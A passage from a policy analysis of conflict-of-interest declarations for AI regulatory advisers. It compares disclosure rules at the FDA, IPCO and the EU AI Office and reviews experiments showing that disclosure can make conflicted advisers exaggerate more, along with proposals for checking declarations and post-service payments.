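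| FDA committee members | Investments, consulting, grants and other links, including those of close family | FDA staff, who rely mainly on the member's word | The form is confidential, but the FDA announces some interests | Before each meeting |
| UK government advisers | Varies; often jobs, investments and research funding | The department or public body | Often in part | Varies |

The European AI Office told applicants only that declarations of interest from the chairs, the 13 people who wrote the Code, "might be made publicly available". It made a firmer promise to publish those of the Scientific Panel, whose advice it can ignore.

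International bodies differ just as much. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them.

### What a reader can learn from a declaration

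A published declaration of interests may tell a reader little. The UK government lists the outside jobs of Ian Hogarth, the chair of AISI, including his partnership in the investment firm Plural. It adds that he has interests in "a number of" companies that the department's top official knows about and considers unrelated to AISI's work. It does not name the companies, so a reader cannot judge whether the official was right.

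A technology panel advises the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees British surveillance. In IPCO's *TAP Members Register of Interest July 2025* (2025), one panel member declares that he is a director of an engineering and privacy consultancy that takes "ad-hoc commissions". The entry names the consultancy but not its clients, the people most likely to have an interest in his advice.

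The form for the Scientific Panel is more thorough, but it also has gaps. Suppose that Google gave a member's laboratory free computing time in 2024. The member would have to name Google, give the dates and describe the support. But the European Commission does not ask for the amount, so a reader might not be able to tell €5,000 of computing time from €5 million.

The second member owns €9,000 of shares in each of three AI developers. He can answer "no" to the question about shares, because the question covers only holdings of more than €10,000 in one company or at least 5% of its votes. The form would show his €27,000 total only if he chose to mention it under "other relevant information". The form's definition of close family also leaves out brothers, sisters and unmarried partners who have not registered their relationship.

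The form covers the ties that critics of safety organisations worry about. Members must list research support from non-profits with an interest in the panel's work, and any position in which they "defended an opinion" on it. These include a grant from a foundation that funds AI safety research and a job campaigning for stricter rules.

The European Commission publishes members' declarations of interests only while they serve, and it asks search engines not to show them. Someone who wants to compare a former member's new job with her old declaration must have saved a copy. The Commission's rules also do not require officials to publish which members they exclude from which tasks. A reader could learn that a member owns shares in a developer without learning whether she stepped out when the panel discussed that developer's model.

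### The coin-jar experiment

Disclosure is supposed to help people by warning them to treat advice with caution, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that it can have the opposite effect. They had 147 Carnegie Mellon students estimate the value of coins in six jars. Some students were advisers, who examined each jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The others were estimators, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read a suggestion and made their own guess. Estimators could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess.

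Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the estimator guessed too high. Half of the estimators with conflicted advisers saw a note in large bold type, directly under the suggestion, that explained how the adviser earned money. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title as the paper, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the average results.

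| | No conflict | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount by which it exceeded the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the conflicted advisers raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators who saw the disclosure trusted the advice less, but their guesses moved only about $2.50 further from the suggestions. Their errors were 30% larger than those of estimators who saw no disclosure, and they earned 21% less, though the difference in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

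The researchers offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is *moral licensing*, in which an adviser feels freer to exaggerate because the listener has been warned. The other is *strategic exaggeration*, in which an adviser expects the listener to discount the advice and exaggerates to compensate.

Students tended to undervalue the jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. Inflated advice therefore sometimes moved a guess closer to the truth by accident, and a sensible estimator who distrusted it could end up further away. Because the coins were not an ideal test, Cain and his colleagues ran another experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and conflicted advisers in the disclosure group had to write out the warning by hand.

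The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. Estimators again discounted the advice too little, and disclosure cut their earnings from $1.37 to $0.87 per house, a statistically significant drop this time.

### Studies that limit or contradict the result

In 2019 Sunita Sah, who has also worked with Cain, repeated the main experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict of interest. But Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure changed the guesses or accuracy of the people they advised, and noted that the 2011 experiment hadn't either. The evidence that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people they advise.

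Other experiments found that disclosure can reduce bias. Cain and Banker (2020) discuss three of them in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure helped when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found that it helped when people could punish bad advisers, and Sah found that it helped when advisers had a strong professional norm of putting clients first.

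Cain and Banker think these experiments made dishonesty too easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so an estimator who later saw the answer could often tell that an adviser had lied. In Church and Kuang's experiment, anyone who chose to punish a bad adviser automatically succeeded. Real experts usually work with more uncertainty and may sincerely believe their own biased advice.

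The objection is convincing, but Cain was defending his own earlier findings. The article states that its authors "had no conflicts of interest to disclose", which is accurate if only financial interests count. Deck and Tracy give him some independent support in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. They ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse. They also thought it might be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

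AI advice has more in common with the experiments in which disclosure failed. An expert who tests a model for a week and calls it safe can defend that conclusion even if a tie influenced her, and nobody may learn whether she was right. However, the students in those experiments were anonymous and played for a few dollars, while a panel member who exaggerates in front of 59 colleagues risks her professional reputation.

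### What an official can do that the public cannot

A member of the public who reads that an adviser has shares in OpenAI can only trust the advice less, and has to guess how much less. Most estimators in the experiments guessed badly. An official who reads the same declaration can appoint another expert, tell the adviser to sell the shares, or keep her out of one discussion. The official can do any of these without working out how much the shares would have changed her advice. Keeping her out of the discussion also prevents her from giving exaggerated advice in it.

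Cain accepted that disclosure should help people who know from experience how much to discount biased advice, and gave managers in government agencies as an example. This applies less to an AI regulator with few technical staff, because its officials meet many advisers but seldom find out which ones were right about a model's dangers. They are therefore better at deciding who should take part than at judging how much to discount a conflicted adviser's advice.

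Officials can also find it awkward to act on a declaration. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which disclosure pressured people to follow advice they distrusted, because rejecting it would have looked like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when they could reject the advice privately. An official who relies on an unpaid professor's goodwill may feel similar pressure when the professor declares a consulting contract. It would help if someone who does not work with the professor made the decision.

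The Scientific Panel's arrangements only partly achieve this. Its Secretariat manages conflicts of interest, but one of the two bodies that run the Secretariat is the AI Office, which needs the experts' help. American universities have a comparable problem. Bruton and Sacco argue in *What's It To Me?* that disclosure protects research less than people generally acknowledge, and note that officials at a researcher's own institution review the conflicts she declares. A university that benefits from her funding has a reason to conclude that the funding is harmless.

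The 57 panel members who cannot see a company's confidential documents are much like the estimators who knew about the adviser's conflict of interest but had only seen the jar from a distance. Declarations of interest by the three members who read the documents give the other members little protection, so officials need to deal with conflicts before choosing those three.

Publication is still useful because it lets outsiders check the officials, as reporters did with David Sacks's waivers.

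### The Digital Markets Act workshops

In March 2024 the Commission held public workshops on how the largest technology companies were complying with the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits their power over smaller businesses and users. It received nearly 4,000 registrations and asked participants to declare any link to the companies. In *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, Silva, Vranken and Bank compared the list of participants with court cases, lobbying registers and company websites. They found that about one in five registered participants came from law firms, lobbying firms, trade associations and other organisations linked to the companies. The companies' own employees brought the total to 26%.

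The researchers, who work for three groups critical of corporate lobbying, first reported that most of these participants had hidden their links. They later published a correction because the Commission's list had left out most people's answers, and many participants had declared their links. The study therefore does not show that one in five had an undeclared tie, and the true share is unclear. It also counts links between organisations, and more than half of the linked participants came from law firms, where an individual lawyer may never have worked for the client in question.

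Commission officials told the study's researchers that they had mostly taken registrants' answers about their interests at face value because they lacked time. About 80 officials worked on the Act, or one for every 50 registrations. They also used the answers to help decide who could attend in person, giving priority to civil society groups and businesses that depend on the large companies. Someone with a link to one of the large companies therefore had a reason not to mention it.

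The incomplete list also led the researchers to accuse honest participants of hiding their links. One trade association had to produce documents to prove it had declared its members. A regulator that publishes declarations carelessly may discourage the experts who fill them in properly.

### Payments after an adviser's service

Even a complete and honest declaration cannot include money that nobody has offered yet. In 2018, Science published Charles Piller's investigation of doctors who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. Piller looked up the doctors' later payments in Open Payments, a federal database of drug company payments to doctors. Between 2013 and 2016, 40 of the 107 doctors received more than $10,000 each in payments or research support from the makers of drugs they had reviewed or from competitors. Of these, 26 received more than $100,000, including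 seven who received more than $1 million.

The payments don't prove that anyone voted in hope of a reward, because companies want to work with leading specialists, who are also the people the FDA invites as advisers. Some of the money also paid for research at universities. Jonathan Halperin, a cardiologist, told *Science* that nearly $2 million listed under his name had gone to another university for a study whose data he helped monitor. Still, a doctor who knows that companies often hire former advisers has a reason to stay on good terms with those companies, even if nobody promises her anything. Halperin agreed that expecting future rewards can cause bias.

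*Science* also found older ties that the FDA had not announced. Of the 17 doctors who later received the most money, 11 had acknowledged in journal articles that a competitor supported them around the time of their FDA service. Five of the 11 also had support from the maker of a drug they reviewed. The FDA had issued no waivers. It may have known about the ties and considered them harmless, or the doctors may have left them off their forms. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the FDA refused to release one form on privacy grounds and said it could not find two others.

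Regular staff can have the same incentive. *Science* found that 11 of 16 FDA medical examiners who had worked on these drugs and then left for new jobs were employed by or consulting for companies they had recently regulated.

### What better declarations would cost

The FDA and workshop cases suggest that a regulator should compare declarations with other records. The AI Office already checks panel applicants against public information, such as their publications. At two hours per person, a full check of the 60 panel members would take one person about three weeks, while checking the nearly 1,000 people in the Code's plenary would have taken more than a year. An office with few staff could check rapporteurs and contributors thoroughly, since they write the drafts and see confidential documents, and check only a sample of everyone else.

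Public records would still omit most consulting fees, because AI has no equivalent of Open Payments. The AI Office could ask the 28 companies that signed the Code to search their accounts for payments to the 60 panel members. The Office would have to do little more than send a letter, and the search would also find payments that an expert had forgotten. It would not find money that reached an expert through a consultancy or a foundation, and companies might refuse unless the members consented.

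Asking for amounts would take even less effort, and the workshop study shows why they matter. The App Association, a trade group that spoke favourably about Apple's compliance, has confirmed that half of its $13.5 million budget comes from Apple. European Digital Rights, a campaign network that has filed complaints against Apple, received 1.5% of its budget from the company. Both would appear as "funded by Apple" in a register that gave only names. Experts may dislike publishing their fees, but broad bands, such as €10,000 to €50,000, would give officials most of what they need. The bands should start low enough to include small shareholdings, because several of them can add up to a large one.

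Rules about payments after service would take up little staff time, but they would lose the regulator the most experts. Some medical organisations already ask doctors who write treatment guidelines to avoid financial ties to affected companies for a period afterwards. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, told *Science* that a ban on later payments would be "thorny" but was worth discussing even if the government lost some experts. An AI regulator would probably lose more, because it would be asking experts who are mostly unpaid to turn down paid work as well.

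A narrower rule would keep more advisers. The AI Office could ask the few members who had read a developer's confidential documents to take no money from that developer or its close competitors for a year, and could pay them more in return. Other members could report any new job or payment from a developer during the year after they leave. Reporting would not stop a company from rewarding a helpful adviser, but it would let the Office see whether developers later tended to hire the members who had been easiest on them.
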